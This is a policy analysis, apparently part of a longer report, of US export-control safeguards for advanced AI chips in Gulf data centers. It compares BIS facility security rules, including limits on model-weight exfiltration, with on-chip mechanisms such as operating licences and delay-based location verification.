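Later statements added names for the safeguards but few details. In April 2026 the State Department said the UAE would keep its access to American AI chips "with demonstrable security compliance". It also acknowledged G42's progress on a "Regulated Technology Environment", which was already operating, according to Bloomberg Government's *US, UAE to ‘Deepen’ AI Export Controls Talks After Joint Meeting* (2026).

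The department said G42 and its American partners were still "exploring" a common operating picture, a term that usually means a shared, up-to-date view of the same information. But G42 had said in its press release about the November approval, carried in AAP's *G42 Receives U.S. Approval for Advanced AI Chip Exports*, that the licensing built on a common operating picture developed with the United States. The department and G42 may have meant different things by the phrase. If they meant the same thing, G42 had described it as finished when it was still under discussion five months later.

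The chips arrived slowly. Just Security reports that Humain received at least some in December 2025. The UAE's ambassador to Washington said the first batch under his country's 2025 agreement arrived in May 2026, according to Middle East AI News' *US to ease AI chip export rules for UAE*.

### The UAE moves from licences to a list

BIS changed the arrangement for the UAE in July 2026. The rule, *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (Federal Register, 2026), still requires a licence to send advanced chips to the UAE unless the recipient and all end users are on an approved list. The list includes UAE government agencies, G42 and its cloud company Core42, as well as eight American companies and their subsidiaries: Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI.

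Like validated end-user status, this approval covers repeated shipments to a named recipient. But BIS did not impose the 2024 program's security, reporting and inspection duties, and G42 and Core42 can receive chips at any of their addresses in the UAE. BIS justified the change by citing the UAE's export control system and its military and commercial ties to the United States. BIS also noted that it has an export control officer in the country.

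*BIS Liberalizes Export Licensing Rules for Shipments to the UAE* (Egan, Leiter and colleagues, 2026) explains that the listed companies must still follow the separate US rules on prohibited end uses and end users. G42 and Core42 have only temporary approval. BIS says in the preamble that they must become US companies by 6 April 2027 or apply again to stay on the list, but the regulatory text ends their approval on that date unless BIS gives notice otherwise.

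Just Security argues that the change removed limits on Chinese remote access to data centers in the UAE, because those limits were in licences that no longer apply. That analysis predates the November 2026 remote-access rule, which requires a licence for chips intended for data centers that sell large amounts of computing power to companies from arms-embargoed countries. BIS did not explain in the July rule what would happen to the conditions on chips that companies had already received under licence.

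G42 welcomed the rule and said it remained committed to "maintaining rigorous safeguards", but did not describe them. The July rule did not extend the same treatment to Saudi Arabia, so Humain still needed individual licences.

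## The detailed security standards written in January 2025

When the Commerce Department announced the Gulf approvals, it called the security requirements "rigorous" but did not publish them. The most detailed public account of what US officials wanted from a foreign data center is Supplement No. 10 to Part 748 of the export regulations, a list of 19 numbered paragraphs. It was part of the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Bureau of Industry and Security published in *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025).

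BIS never enforced these standards. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule, but Commerce announced plans to rescind the rule two days before that deadline, according to the law firm Pillsbury. Companies would not have had to comply with the paragraphs on buildings, computer systems and staff until January 2026. The supplement therefore describes security measures that officials wanted but that operators may not have put in place.

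Where the 2024 rule had asked operators to describe their own security, the supplement often set duties that an inspector could test:

| Subject | October 2024 | January 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Building | Describe the physical security at each site | No windows around the servers, and either patrols or intrusion sensors with a 15-minute response |
| Computer systems | Supply a cybersecurity plan | Meet a named US government standard, with a yearly outside assessment |
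| Staff | Describe the policies on who can enter or log in | Check sanctions lists and employment histories before allowing unescorted access |
| Chinese equipment | Supply a plan for keeping it out | Show that the company does not depend on certain chips and network equipment |
| Model weights | No specific duty | Store them on dedicated devices and limit how fast data can leave |

Some requirements remained vague. For example, an operator needed a track record of respecting human rights or a "credible plan" to do so, but BIS did not say what would make a plan credible.

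BIS also split Data Center VEU status in two. Companies based in the United States or 18 close partners, including Japan, Germany and Taiwan, could apply for universal status, a single approval for data centers anywhere except Macau and the arms-embargoed countries. They could put no more than 25% of their AI computing power outside those 19 countries and no more than 7% in any one of those other countries, and American companies had to keep at least half of theirs in the United States. Companies based elsewhere, such as G42, could apply for national status, which covered one country at a time. Each company's limit in each country rose from 633 million TPP in early 2025 to about 5.1 billion in 2027. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* cites a White House estimate that 26.9 million TPP is roughly 1,700 advanced chips, so the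 limits equal about 40,000 and 320,000 chips. BIS said it had set the limits about a year behind what the most advanced models would need.

### The building

The ban on windows applied to "server core areas", the rooms that house the servers. Operators had to protect the perimeter with either round-the-clock guard patrols or an intrusion detection system, whose sensors raise an alarm when someone crosses the boundary. If they chose sensors, someone had to respond to each alarm within 15 minutes.

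Fifteen minutes is probably too short for thieves to remove and load many heavy server racks, but it may be long enough for an intruder to take one storage drive. The standard is therefore better suited to preventing bulk theft of chips than theft of a model.

BIS also applied three sections of *UFC 4-010-05* (2023), a US Defense Department building standard for rooms where people handle classified intelligence. Two are fairly easy to check. Emergency exits must have no handles or other hardware on the outside, and their alarms must stay on at all hours. When a room is empty, sensors must cover the outer doors and any other opening large enough for a person, such as a roof hatch. The alarm system needs 24 hours of backup power.

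The section on walls is much less helpful, because it doesn't tell an operator how strong its walls must be. It refers to suggested designs in another document and explains why a builder might depart from them, for example because a wall has to bear weight. BIS did not cite the section of the Defense Department's standard that explains who chooses between standard, reinforced and vault construction.

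Data centers also needed procedures to "address and prevent seizure of chips", but BIS did not say who might seize them. Guards can stop burglars but can do little against police or soldiers sent by the host government. An operator could perhaps plan to warn BIS and erase sensitive data, but it would still lose the chips.

### Computer systems and the yearly assessment

For cybersecurity, BIS required operators to meet the "FedRAMP High" level of NIST 800-53, a catalogue of security measures that American agencies use for their own systems. FedRAMP is the US government's program for approving cloud services, and High is its strictest level, for unclassified data whose loss could do severe damage. This requirement was much clearer than the 2024 preamble's reference to "relevant NIST standards".

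BIS then listed nine measures from the catalogue that every operator had to take. One was to post guards at entrances around the clock, so an operator that chose sensors over patrols would still have needed guards. Another was to test the building's defenses by having people try to get past them.

An outside assessor had to attest every year that the data center met the NIST requirements. The assessor needed FedRAMP accreditation and had to have already certified a cloud provider at the High level. BIS could then see the results without sending its small staff to every site.

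The operator would presumably have chosen and paid the assessor, which could make the assessor reluctant to fail the operator. The yearly attestation covered only the NIST requirements, so the assessor did not have to count chips, check employment histories or test the special limits on model weights. For those, BIS relied on the operator to report its own failures and kept the right to audit the operator's records and facilities.

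Operators also had to adopt every best practice in the National Security Agency's *Deploying AI Systems Securely*, along with related recommendations from the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. They had to keep logs of how people used their systems, including any fine-tuning, which is additional training that adapts an existing model. Making the agencies' advice compulsory meant BIS didn't have to write its own technical manual, but advice written for many kinds of organization can be hard to use as a pass-or-fail test.

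The new reporting duties required more information about the hardware and less about how it was used. Operators had to account for chips that had been lost, damaged, moved or resold, which the 2024 rule had not spelled out. But BIS dropped the 2024 requirement to describe how the operator and its customers were using the computing power, and only national operators still had to list their customers.

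The inventory requirement also seems to contain a drafting mistake. Read literally, the count of installed chips covers only data centers in the United States and the 18 partner countries, which leaves out places like the Gulf where diversion was a greater concern. BIS probably did not intend this, since it also asked for each operator's total computing power everywhere outside Macau and the arms-embargoed countries.

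### Checks on people

Operators had to plan how they would vet everyone with access to the building or its systems. Anyone allowed in without an escort had to go through specific checks, starting with a search of US sanctions lists.

BIS said operators should also check employment history and exclude anyone who had worked for the government, military or intelligence service of an arms-embargoed country or Macau, or for any company on the Entity List or a sanctions list. People who had worked for other companies based in those places needed extra vetting for any remaining ties or obligations that might lead them to act on a former employer's behalf.

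This rule screens people by their past employers rather than their nationality. A Chinese engineer who had only ever worked at a French bank could pass, but a French engineer who had once worked for Huawei, which is on the Entity List, could not. G42's own policy bars Chinese nationals from working at its data centers, so it would exclude the Chinese engineer but would not, by itself, exclude the French one.

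BIS set no time limit and made no exception for junior jobs, so someone who had spent a summer as a clerk for the Russian government 20 years earlier would fail the test as written. The rule is easy to apply if the work history is accurate, but a spy could omit the disqualifying job, and an operator in Riyadh might struggle to check employment records in Russia or China.

Background checks also cannot identify somewho becomes a risk after being hired. Operators therefore needed an insider-threat program, a system for noticing and dealing with employees who might misuse their access. For example, logs and reports from colleagues could reveal that a technician with a clean work history had started copying large files at night.

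### Owners, partners and suppliers

The Bureau of Industry and Security required that no company or government from an arms-embargoed country or Macau own, control or influence an operator, because even an operator with excellent guards could be under a foreign government's influence. Officials would judge this partly by the rules for American companies that handle classified information. They would also consider the operator's finances, any history of unauthorized technology transfers, and counterintelligence concerns about its owners and managers.

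Operators had to report stakes held by companies from those places and debts owed to those companies. BIS exempted investments below 1% or $1 million, whichever was lower, but only in operators whose shares traded mainly on a stock exchange in one of the 19 countries. Such an operator worth $10 billion had to report any stake of at least $1 million, or 0.01% of the company. An operator listed only in Abu Dhabi had no exemption and would have had to report even smaller stakes.

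The operator and its parent companies could not have ties to certain foreign military or intelligence bodies, including through joint research. They also had to follow US limits on investing in sensitive technology abroad as if they were US companies. For a company such as G42, these requirements would have made part of its voluntary break with China a continuing legal duty.

BIS made the ban on Chinese equipment more specific. Operators had to show that they did not depend on advanced chips or advanced networking equipment from companies based in arms-embargoed countries or Macau, or on equipment and services that the Federal Communications Commission had listed as security risks. The 2024 wording could have covered a cooling fan. The new version focused on equipment that could give someone access to data or replace controlled American chips.

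The rule also settled a question from 2024 about leased buildings. A chip owner could rent space from someone else, but it had to tell BIS who controlled access to the building. The owner had to apply for approval, and if another company operated the chips, that company needed approval too. Others involved, such as a landlord that provided the guards, might have to give written assurances.

The supplement also made national operators eligible only if their government had an arrangement with the United States, although another part of the rule provides only that officials "may" seek assurances. If either government withdrew from the arrangement, BIS could revoke the operator's status.

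### Chips in transit and at the end of their lives

The operator's responsibility began before the chips reached the data center. It and the supplier had to choose vetted shipping companies, record who held the chips at every stage, protect them against theft and tampering, and inspect them on arrival. If 500 chips left Taiwan and only 480 reached Riyadh, the record should show who had the other 20 when they went missing.

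The operator had 30 days to report a theft. Thieves could move the chips through several countries in that time, so the deadline seems more useful for investigating a theft than for stopping one in progress.

When retiring a chip, the operator had to erase any data on it and dispose of it in a way that others could verify. Otherwise, an operator could protect its chips for five years and then sell them to a broker who sends them to an unapproved buyer.

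### The six-month rule for model weights

BIS treated stolen weights as a more serious problem than stolen chips in one respect, because a thief can send a copied model anywhere almost instantly. The thief can also more easily remove the safeguards that stop the model from helping with, say, a biological weapon. BIS was concerned that a single theft could give an attacker permanent access to everything the model could do.

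The special rules applied to models trained with at least 10^26 computational operations whose developers had not published the weights. BIS exempted models no more capable than the best published one, because a thief would gain nothing beyond what was already freely available. Operators had to keep the protected weights on devices that no other organization used. They could store the weights outside the 19 countries only in a facility owned or run by a company based in one of those countries. Microsoft could therefore have kept such a model in its own UAE data center, but G42 could not have kept one in a facility that it both owned and ran.

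BIS also wanted to limit how quickly anyone could copy the weights over a network. For every connection or program that gave direct or indirect access to the weights, operators had to work out how fast it needed to send data for its normal purpose, monitor the flow and block anything faster. If someone could extract the whole model in six months or less at the permitted rate, the operator had to restrict that connection or program to a narrow set of approved requests, such as asking the model a question.

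To find the cutoff, divide the size of the model by the number of seconds in six months. A model with 500 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up one terabyte, or 1,000,000,000,000 bytes. Six months is about 182.5 days:

182.5 × 24 × 60 × 60 = 15,768,000 seconds

1,000,000,000,000 ÷ 15,768,000 ≈ 63,400 bytes per second

The cutoff for this model is therefore about 63 kilobytes per second, and a model twice the size would have a cutoff twice as high. An ordinary office network connection is about 2,000 times faster:

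| Rate at which data leaves | Time to copy one terabyte |
|---|---|
| 50 kilobytes per second | About 231 days |
| 63 kilobytes per second | About six months |
| 400 kilobytes per second | About 29 days |
| 125 megabytes per second (a one-gigabit connection) | About 2 hours and 13 minutes |

An operator would have to drastically slow its engineers' network connection to the machines holding the weights, or replace it with a tool that allowed only a few specific actions. Either would make routine work harder, since engineers sometimes need to move very large files.

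A popular chatbot would also exceed the cutoff. Sending 1,000 users 400 characters of text per second each would take about 400 kilobytes per second. BIS allowed this as long as users could reach the model only through a narrow, carefully reviewed interface that let them ask questions and receive answers but not request the file containing the weights.

BIS did not explain in the preamble why it chose six months. One plausible reason is that a slow theft gives the operator more time to notice, and the model may be less valuable by the time the thief has all of it.

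The rule has some gaps. BIS set the test for each interface separately, so a thief who used ten connections at 50 kilobytes per second each could copy the terabyte in about 23 days. Compressing the weights would also shorten the theft, and BIS did not say whether operators should base the calculation on the compressed size. Network limits would not stop a technician from walking out with a storage drive, so the operator would still depend on guards and staff checks.

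The six-month rule may no longer apply to anything. The supplement was still in the Code of Federal Regulations in August 2026, but Morrison Foerster reports that the November 2026 rule removed the export control category that defined the protected models.

### Hardware protection in a facility standard

The supplement mainly covered buildings, staff and networks, but paragraph 14(d) also required operators to install "software and hardware mechanisms to detect and defeat tampering". The facility-based approach therefore already included some hardware protection.

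BIS did not say whether that protection had to be in the chip, the server or the rack. An operator might have used a switch that recorded when someone opened a server, and software that would not start if someone had altered it. Operators cannot redesign Nvidia's chips, so they would have had to use the manufacturer's existing features or add protection around the chip.

This was much less than researchers were proposing for on-chip mechanisms. BIS did not require chips to report their location, limit their own use or stop working after an illegal sale. It also made the operator responsible for choosing and running the protection. The protection could help an honest operator catch a thief or a dishonest technician, but a dishonest operator could switch it off or ignore its warnings.

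BIS came closer to the researchers' ideas in the application form for national operators. It asked how they would verify that chips had not left the country and gave "ping times to nearby secure servers" as an example. A ping time is the time between sending a computer a short message and receiving its reply. Signals in fiber-optic cable travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so a computer that replies within 10 milliseconds can be no more than about 1,000 kilometers away, because the signal has to travel both ways. If a chip were moved from Riyadh to Shenzhen, more than 6,000 kilometers away, its reply to a server in Riyadh would take at least 60 milliseconds.

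Applicants only had to describe their ability to make such checks, and BIS did not require them to use pings. A fast reply to a ping shows only that some computer nearby answered. The operator could sell the chips and leave an ordinary computer in Riyadh to reply, unless each chip could prove its identity in a way the operator could not copy.

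## The officials' case for securing the facility

US officials never published a comparison of facility-based conditions and on-chip mechanisms. Their remarks about chip tracking in March 2024 help explain why the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) was not ready to require anything inside the chip, and their stated aims for the data center rules of October 2024 and January 2025 explain why it wanted secure data centers. No official combined these into a single argument, so part of their case is a reconstruction.

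### "No technological silver bullet"

On 27 March 2024 a reporter asked BIS officials about researchers' proposals to track exported chips by location, much as GPS does, and to build in a mechanism that would let a chip run only in ways its export licence allowed. Alan Estevez, the under secretary who ran BIS, replied, "There's no technological silver bullet out there," according to Export Compliance Daily's *No Plans to Mandate Location, Tech Monitoring of Chip Exports*. He said someone would have to show that such a measure was "workable" before BIS tried to mandate it.

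As a senior Pentagon logistics official, Estevez had "spent a lot of time" trying to track sensitive items in shipping containers. "It's not as easy as we think," he said. The comparison is imperfect because a container may spend weeks at sea without power or a network connection, while a chip in a working data center has both. But the Pentagon was presumably tracking its own cargo, and an export control mechanism has to work even when the chip's owner wants it to fail.

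Two of Estevez's colleagues were also noncommittal. Matthew Axelrod, who led export enforcement, called the ideas "interesting". Thea Kendler, the assistant secretary for export administration, said BIS already expected companies to find out where their chips were going but was "not mandating that specific tracking". Estevez added that good ideas sometimes come to fruition.

The officials were putting off controls built into AI chips without rejecting them. As an alternative, Kendler described exporters' own checks on their customers. The officials did not offer data center security as the better choice, and BIS did not announce its data center program for another six months.

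The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had also asked for hardware proposals itself, and its October 2023 chip rule included an example. A set of up to 256 AI chips could exchange data at high speed, but its connection to anything outside the set would be limited to one gigabyte per second in at least one direction. Each chip might prove its identity to the others with a digital signature, using a secret key stored in tamperproof circuitry. A buyer could then train small or medium-sized models but would struggle to combine thousands of chips to train the largest ones.

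BIS wanted designs that would be difficult to circumvent in return for exempting such chips from its controls. It also asked how long the designs would take to reach the market, what they would cost and whether anyone would buy them. Chaudhry and Klein (2024) welcomed the request that February on behalf of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from AI, and told BIS about a new project to improve on-chip governance.

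Estevez did not mention the responses in his reported remarks a month later. The remarks are compatible with continued interest in the 2023 idea, because it was an incentive. A manufacturer could add the limit and gain the exemption, or leave its chips as they were. An official could oppose a mandate and still want manufacturers to add the limit voluntarily.

### Estevez's tests for a new control

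The day after the news conference, Estevez (2024) said in *Keynote Remarks BIS Update Conference 2024* that before imposing a control, BIS asked whether it would achieve its objective, how it would affect American technological leadership, whether it would have side effects, whether allies would join in, and whether BIS could enforce it. The prepared text does not mention chip hardware or data center vetting, but these questions give some idea of how he might have compared them.

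An on-chip mandate would have been a poor enforcement tool in March 2024, since Estevez had not yet seen evidence that it would work. It might also have weakened US technological leadership if foreign customers had turned to other suppliers.

The same speech contains some of the best evidence that the data center approach had its own enforcement problem. BIS had 150 enforcement agents to monitor more than 30 million export transactions a year. Its licensing workload had doubled since 2012 to more than 40,000 cases a year, while its core budget had stayed essentially flat since 2010 after inflation. With so few resources, BIS seemed poorly suited to inspecting data centers overseas.

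Inspections may have been feasible because there were few buildings to inspect. BIS expected ten applications under the October 2024 rule, and Estevez said in a January 2025 CSIS interview, *Reflecting on the Commerce Department’s Role in Protecting Critical Technology*, that only a few companies operate at the largest scale around the world. If each application covered three data centers, visiting every site twice a year would take 60 trips. That is a lot of travel but not impossible, though the operator would still be unobserved almost all the time.

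### What officials wanted from the rules

BIS did not discuss on-chip mechanisms in the preamble to the October 2024 rule, so it gave no reason there for leaving them out.

BIS mainly argued that operators could put advanced chips in "highly trusted environments" in some countries to which exports needed a licence. The trust depends on the building and its operators, since the chip is the same everywhere. According to the preamble in the Federal Register, these exports could bring wider benefits from AI, such as better access to health care and education. BIS wanted them to be "quick and reliable", with conditions that matched the risks of each case.

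In its press release, BIS said it aimed to ensure high standards of physical security and cybersecurity at data centers that house advanced AI. It also aimed to reduce paperwork for industry, because an operator would satisfy the requirements "up front".

The preamble to the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 did not discuss on-chip mechanisms either, although the rule required some protection against tampering. But in the preamble, the Bureau of Industry and Security came closer to explaining why it was regulating places. It said that a strategy focused on "the physical locations of model weights and large clusters" of chips would let people around the world keep using even the most advanced models online. For example, a hospital in Kenya could use an American model running in a secure data center in Abu Dhabi without owning any controlled chips.

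This is a good argument for controlling where the most powerful systems are, but it gives no reason to prefer guards and audits to on-chip mechanisms, because a chip that reliably reported its location would serve the same purpose. BIS said officials had consulted technical experts on "the most effective means" of controlling the spread of advanced AI, but it did not say which options they had compared.

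Estevez said in the CSIS interview, the day after BIS announced the rule, that the policy aimed to guard against adversaries' use of AI and set security requirements for data centers while "allowing commercial trade to go on". He mentioned stolen model weights and remote access but not hardware mechanisms.

### Inferred reasons: time and existing powers

Officials may have had other reasons for starting with the facility. Those below are inferences from the rules and the circumstances of the time, and no official publicly gave any of them as a reason for passing over on-chip mechanisms.

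Speed is a likely reason officials chose to secure the facility. Guards and customer checks work with any chip, including those already on sale, and operators could apply to the program as soon as BIS announced it. A mechanism that needed new circuitry would have protected only later chips. BIS asked in 2023 how long such designs would take to reach the market, which suggests that it did not think they were ready.

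Some of the technology did exist, however. In December, CNAS (2024) pointed out that Apple uses hardware mechanisms to keep unauthorized apps off iPhones, and that Google uses one to check remotely whether chips in its data centers have been compromised. Google's task is easier than BIS's would be, because Google is checking chips in its own buildings and has no reason to falsify the results.

A lack of time also explains the 2024 policy better than the rules that followed. In January 2025 BIS set limits on computing power through 2027 and gave operators a year to meet its standards for buildings, computer systems and staff. It could similarly have required controls built into chips and set a later deadline for them.

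Officials probably also liked that BIS could build on its 2007 validated end-user program and that no manufacturer had to redesign a product. Avoiding a redesign may have appealed to an agency with little experience of making chips. Estevez told CSIS that almost nobody on his team had ever made a semiconductor, and that BIS "didn't get the parameter exactly right" in its 2022 controls and had to adjust it the next year. After misjudging a performance threshold, officials had good reason to be careful about specifying a security feature.

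Legal authority is the weaker of the two reasons. In 2023 BIS proposed exempting chips with built-in limits from its control list, which it changes regularly, so existing powers could support a hardware approach too. Avoiding the need to redesign chips was a stronger reason, but it shifted much of the work to operators, who had to secure their buildings and document what they had done, and to the officials who had to judge the results.

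Foreign buyers might also have refused a chip that Washington could switch off. Estevez described a similar fear in the CSIS interview, saying that a software update could turn a Chinese car into "a brick". He said this was one reason the United States was banning key Chinese components. He did not apply the point to American chips, but a customer in the Gulf could easily do so. He also said that hurting American companies enough to damage innovation would be a national security risk.

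This objection applies mainly to mechanisms that can disable a chip. A chip that only reported its location would be less alarming, though some buyers might still object. BIS's 2023 idea would have made chips with a built-in limit easier to buy than ordinary ones, which might have made up for the limit.

### Inferred reasons: people, models and governments

The best-supported inference is that conditions on facilities can address more kinds of risk than controls built into chips. A chip that reports its location can show that someone has moved it to Shenzhen, but not that a technician has copied a model onto a storage drive or that a customer in Singapore is working for a Chinese AI company. BIS covered staff and customers in its October 2024 rule and added specific protections for stored models in January 2025.

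Protecting models therefore explains the later rule better than it explains the original program. The duties on customers also depended heavily on what the operator chose to report. Hardware could have helped here because the 256-chip limit would have restricted every customer, including any whose identity the operator had hidden or did not know.

Coverage is a good reason to regulate the data center, but it doesn't explain why BIS left out controls built into the chip, because BIS could have asked for both.

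Officials may also have wanted to involve the host government, which controls the local police and courts and can decide whether to admit American inspectors. BIS sought that government's assurance in October 2024. In January 2025, it offered some countries up to double their standard allocation of computing power if their governments gave suitable assurances.

Kendler had been making the case in the region for some months. At a May 2024 event in Dubai, she said that protecting AI technologies and keeping them from malign uses was critical to BIS's mission, according to the U.S.-U.A.E. Business Council's *Assistant Secretary of Commerce Bullish on Bilateral Strategic Technology Cooperation* (2024). A business group hosted the event, so it shows an effort to win support in the UAE but not a promise from its government.

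The reliability of such a promise would depend on the government that made it. A government able to stop smugglers could also seize the chips or order an operator to accept a forbidden customer.

### An inferred reason: terms that BIS could change

In his March 2024 speech, Estevez said that "export controls cannot be static", and a letter setting a data center's conditions is easier to change than a chip is to replace. Suppose BIS had adopted the 256-chip limit, and developers then found a way to train a dangerous model on 200 chips. If the limit was fixed in the hardware, the chips already sold would keep it for as long as they were in use. With an approved data center, BIS could revise the conditions to reduce how much computing power the operator could offer certain customers.

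This advantage is smaller over on-chip designs that allow changes after sale. Under the operating license that CNAS proposed in January 2024, a regulator might be able to apply new terms each time the chip's key is renewed. A new key could also take effect without the operator's cooperation, whereas a revised letter relies on the operator to comply.

BIS soon relied less on tailored letters, publishing standards in January 2025 for all validated data centers to follow. By then officials seem to have valued predictability as well as flexibility, and companies planning billion-dollar buildings stood to benefit from knowing the terms in advance.

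### Was security the price of Gulf sales?

A more skeptical reading is that the program existed mainly to unblock sales to the Gulf, and that the security conditions were what the US required in exchange. Much of the evidence for this comes from the US government. A US official said the most likely applicants were in places such as the Middle East, according to Reuters' *US sets new rule that could spur AI chips* (2024). Licences for large shipments there had been held up for months. BIS said in its press release that operators would get easier access to chips "in return for" a commitment to meet US security requirements.

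In its January 2025 rule, BIS set a standard allocation of 790 million TPP through 2027 for chips exported under ordinary licences to a country such as Saudi Arabia. That was about 50,000 advanced chips, shared by all buyers using those licences. A single national validated end-user had a 2027 limit of roughly 320,000 chips, more than six times as many. BIS said it wanted the smaller allocations to "encourage such entities to meet the conditions" for validated status.

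But the government made the program harder to join than the older one, so it was probably not interested only in sales. The October 2024 regulation set no limit on quantities, although Freifeld's *US sets new rule that could spur AI chip shipments* (2024) reported that an official said each authorization would limit how much technology a data center could receive. Soon afterward, CSET's *Commerce Considering Country-Specific Chip Export Caps* described reports that the administration was considering limits on exports to particular countries. In January 2025, the administration adopted such limits and extended the licence requirement worldwide.

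Officials also considered sales compatible with security. BIS argued in the AI Diffusion Rule that American developers might need large data centers abroad to stay ahead in AI, and that staying ahead was a national security interest. The Middle East Institute argued similarly in 2026 that the United States needed partnerships in regions such as the Gulf to build more computing capacity than China. On this view, selling chips to a well-guarded data center improves security both by keeping the chips safe and by strengthening American companies.

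Officials can also use the argument to justify sales with weaker safeguards if they come to value the partnership more than the conditions. BIS eased its rules for the UAE in July 2026 without imposing the 2024 program's duties. The Edge Singapore reported that the Commerce Department cited the UAE's steps to protect American technology and its support for the United States in the war against Iran. Just Security said it was unclear what larger American security interest the change served, and warned that it would encourage companies to build critical infrastructure within easy range of drones and missiles.

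A different administration made that decision, so it is weak evidence of what officials wanted in 2024. The skeptical reading of the 2024 program is persuasive about its timing and about why operators would accept its duties, but less so about the duties themselves, which went well beyond what BIS needed if it only wanted to get shipments moving.

### Did officials prefer the facility?

The public record supports the claim that officials adopted the approach they could use immediately and declined to mandate one that Estevez did not think anyone had shown to be workable. It does not support the stronger claim, implied by the word "preferred", that they weighed facility-based conditions against on-chip mechanisms and judged the facility-based conditions to be better. An official who hoped to add on-chip mechanisms a few years later could have made the same decisions.

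The October 2024 preamble does not mention the hardware designs, but that does not show why officials left them out. BIS issued the rule without asking for public comment, so it had no outside proposals to answer and no particular need to mention measures it was not adopting. An internal assessment of the replies to its 2023 request would be better evidence, because it could show whether officials had rejected the designs, set them aside until the technology improved, or never studied them closely.

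## The case for building the safeguard into the chip

When Alan Estevez asked in March 2024 for evidence that on-chip mechanisms were workable, researchers had just published several proposals. CNAS released its report on 8 January. Ten days later, the research organization RAND published *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms*, a working paper by Gabriel Kulp and colleagues that responded to BIS's October 2023 request for hardware ideas. The Future of Life Institute submitted comments to BIS in February.

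The central argument for on-chip safeguards was that they stay with the chip. Guards, cameras and customer checks protect a chip only while it is in the data center. The Techno-Industrial Policy Playbook argued in 2025 that export controls do nothing to make a smuggled chip harder to misuse. An on-chip mechanism could still report the chip's approximate location or stop it from working, whatever the original buyer had told BIS.

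The advocates also thought the existing system was too easy to cheat. CNAS's December 2024 primer, *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain*, says a smuggler can set up a shell company within days for a few thousand dollars, while investigators may need years to expose it. In one reported case, a smuggler installed 2,400 chips in a Malaysian data center to fool inspectors and then shipped them to China. An inspection before the chips left would have found them all in place, but regular signals from the chips themselves might have revealed the move soon after it happened.

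Better information could also make the controls narrower. CNAS argued that officials restrict whole countries because they can't tell who holds a chip after export. It said these broad restrictions burden honest buyers and encourage foreign firms to drop American suppliers. It suggested that Commerce keep presuming approval for exports to places such as the UAE and Vietnam only if the chips have secure location verification, and presume denial for the rest. Chipmakers would then have had a commercial reason to add the feature to chips sold in these markets, where BIS was also offering validated status to data centers.

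The advocates still wanted checks on the facility. Chaudhry and Klein (2024), in *FLI Response to BIS*, expected enforcement to rely heavily at first on export restrictions and the cooperation of data centers, and later mostly on mechanisms in the chip. CNAS wanted a record of who owned each chip and inspections for tampering where necessary.

### A licence that runs out

CNAS's two papers describe slightly different versions of the operating licence. Put together, they work like this:

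1. The chipmaker builds in a security module, a small dedicated processor that the chip's owner cannot easily alter.
2. When the chip starts, the module checks that its firmware is genuine and up to date.
3. The module looks for a valid licence, a short file made for that one chip. The issuer, which could be the manufacturer or a regulator, signs the file with a secret key. The module can check the signature, but the owner cannot forge it.
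4. As the chip works, a meter counts the time or the number of operations against the licence.
5. When the allowance runs out, the chip slows down or stops until the owner loads a new licence.

Suppose a chip performs 10^15 operations per second and the issuer wants a licence to last for 30 days of continuous work:

10^15 × 30 × 24 × 60 × 60 ≈ 2.6 × 10^21 operations

A licence for a fixed number of operations that would last 30 days at one speed would last 60 days at half that speed. Because the limit is on operations, the owner can't extend the licence by tampering with the chip's clock. The chip also doesn't need a constant connection to the issuer, which is why researchers call this version "offline licensing". The issuer can refuse to renew a licence until the owner has installed the latest firmware, so the chipmaker can fix security flaws in chips it has already sold.

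The issuer still has to know when to refuse renewal. In the invented Riyadh example, the operator sold 500 chips on 2 July and did not have to file a report covering the sale until 15 January. A 30-day licence would require a renewal decision much sooner. But if the issuer took the operator's word that the chips were still in Riyadh, it would renew the licences and the buyer in Shenzhen would keep using them. CNAS therefore recommended combining the licence with verification, such as a check on the chip's location.

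CNAS also built on RAND's work on limiting how many chips can exchange data at high speed, the idea BIS had raised in 2023. Each chip could store a list of approved chips and slow or block connections to any others. CNAS wanted the exporter to be able to update the limit after the chips were sold.

### Timing a signed reply

The ping times that BIS mentioned in January 2025 had an obvious weakness, since an ordinary computer left behind in Riyadh could send the replies. Delay-based location verification deals with this by requiring a signature from the chip:

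1. A "landmark" server, a trusted computer at a known place, sends the chip a random number and starts a timer.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and sends the result back.
3. The server stops the timer and checks that the signature came from the right chip.
4. The server converts the elapsed time into the greatest distance the chip could be from it.

The number is different each time, so the owner cannot prepare replies in advance. The distance follows from the same speed as for BIS's pings, about 200 kilometers per millisecond in fiber:

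greatest distance = 200 × round-trip time in milliseconds ÷ 2

A 10-millisecond round trip means the chip is at most 1,000 kilometers away. Indirect cables and busy networks can make the reply slower but not faster. A quick reply therefore rules out distant places, but a slow one proves very little, because the chip could be in China or nearby on a bad connection.

CNAS gives the example of a server in Australia that checks chips sold to Indonesia. If the server is in Darwin and the chips are in Jakarta, about 2,700 kilometers away, a reply takes at least about 27 milliseconds. The Chinese mainland is more than 4,000 kilometers from Darwin, so a reply from there would take at least 40 milliseconds. Any correctly signed reply in under 40 milliseconds therefore shows that the chip is not in mainland China, which leaves about 13 milliseconds for network delays in replies from Jakarta.

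The Gulf is more difficult, because Iran is also under a US arms embargo and is much closer:

| Server | Reply arrives within | Greatest distance | What this rules out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darwin | 40 milliseconds | 4,000 km | Mainland China |
| Riyadh | 10 milliseconds | 1,000 km | China, but not Iran |
| Riyadh | 5 milliseconds | 500 km | China and the Iranian mainland |
| Dubai | 1 millisecond | 100 km | China and the Iranian mainland |

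Checking that chips are in a data center in Dubai would require a server very close by and a fast connection to it, but these requirements could be much looser if the check only had to show that the chips had not gone to China.

*Location Verification for AI Chips*, a May 2024 study from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, compared this method with the alternatives. GPS can be accurate to about three meters, but its signals may not reach inside a data center and can be faked with about $200 of equipment. Positioning by phone masts and wifi is accurate to within a few hundred meters in cities but would typically require an antenna on the chip. Timing replies is accurate only to within 10 to 1,000 kilometers, but it is harder to fake and probably needs no new hardware.

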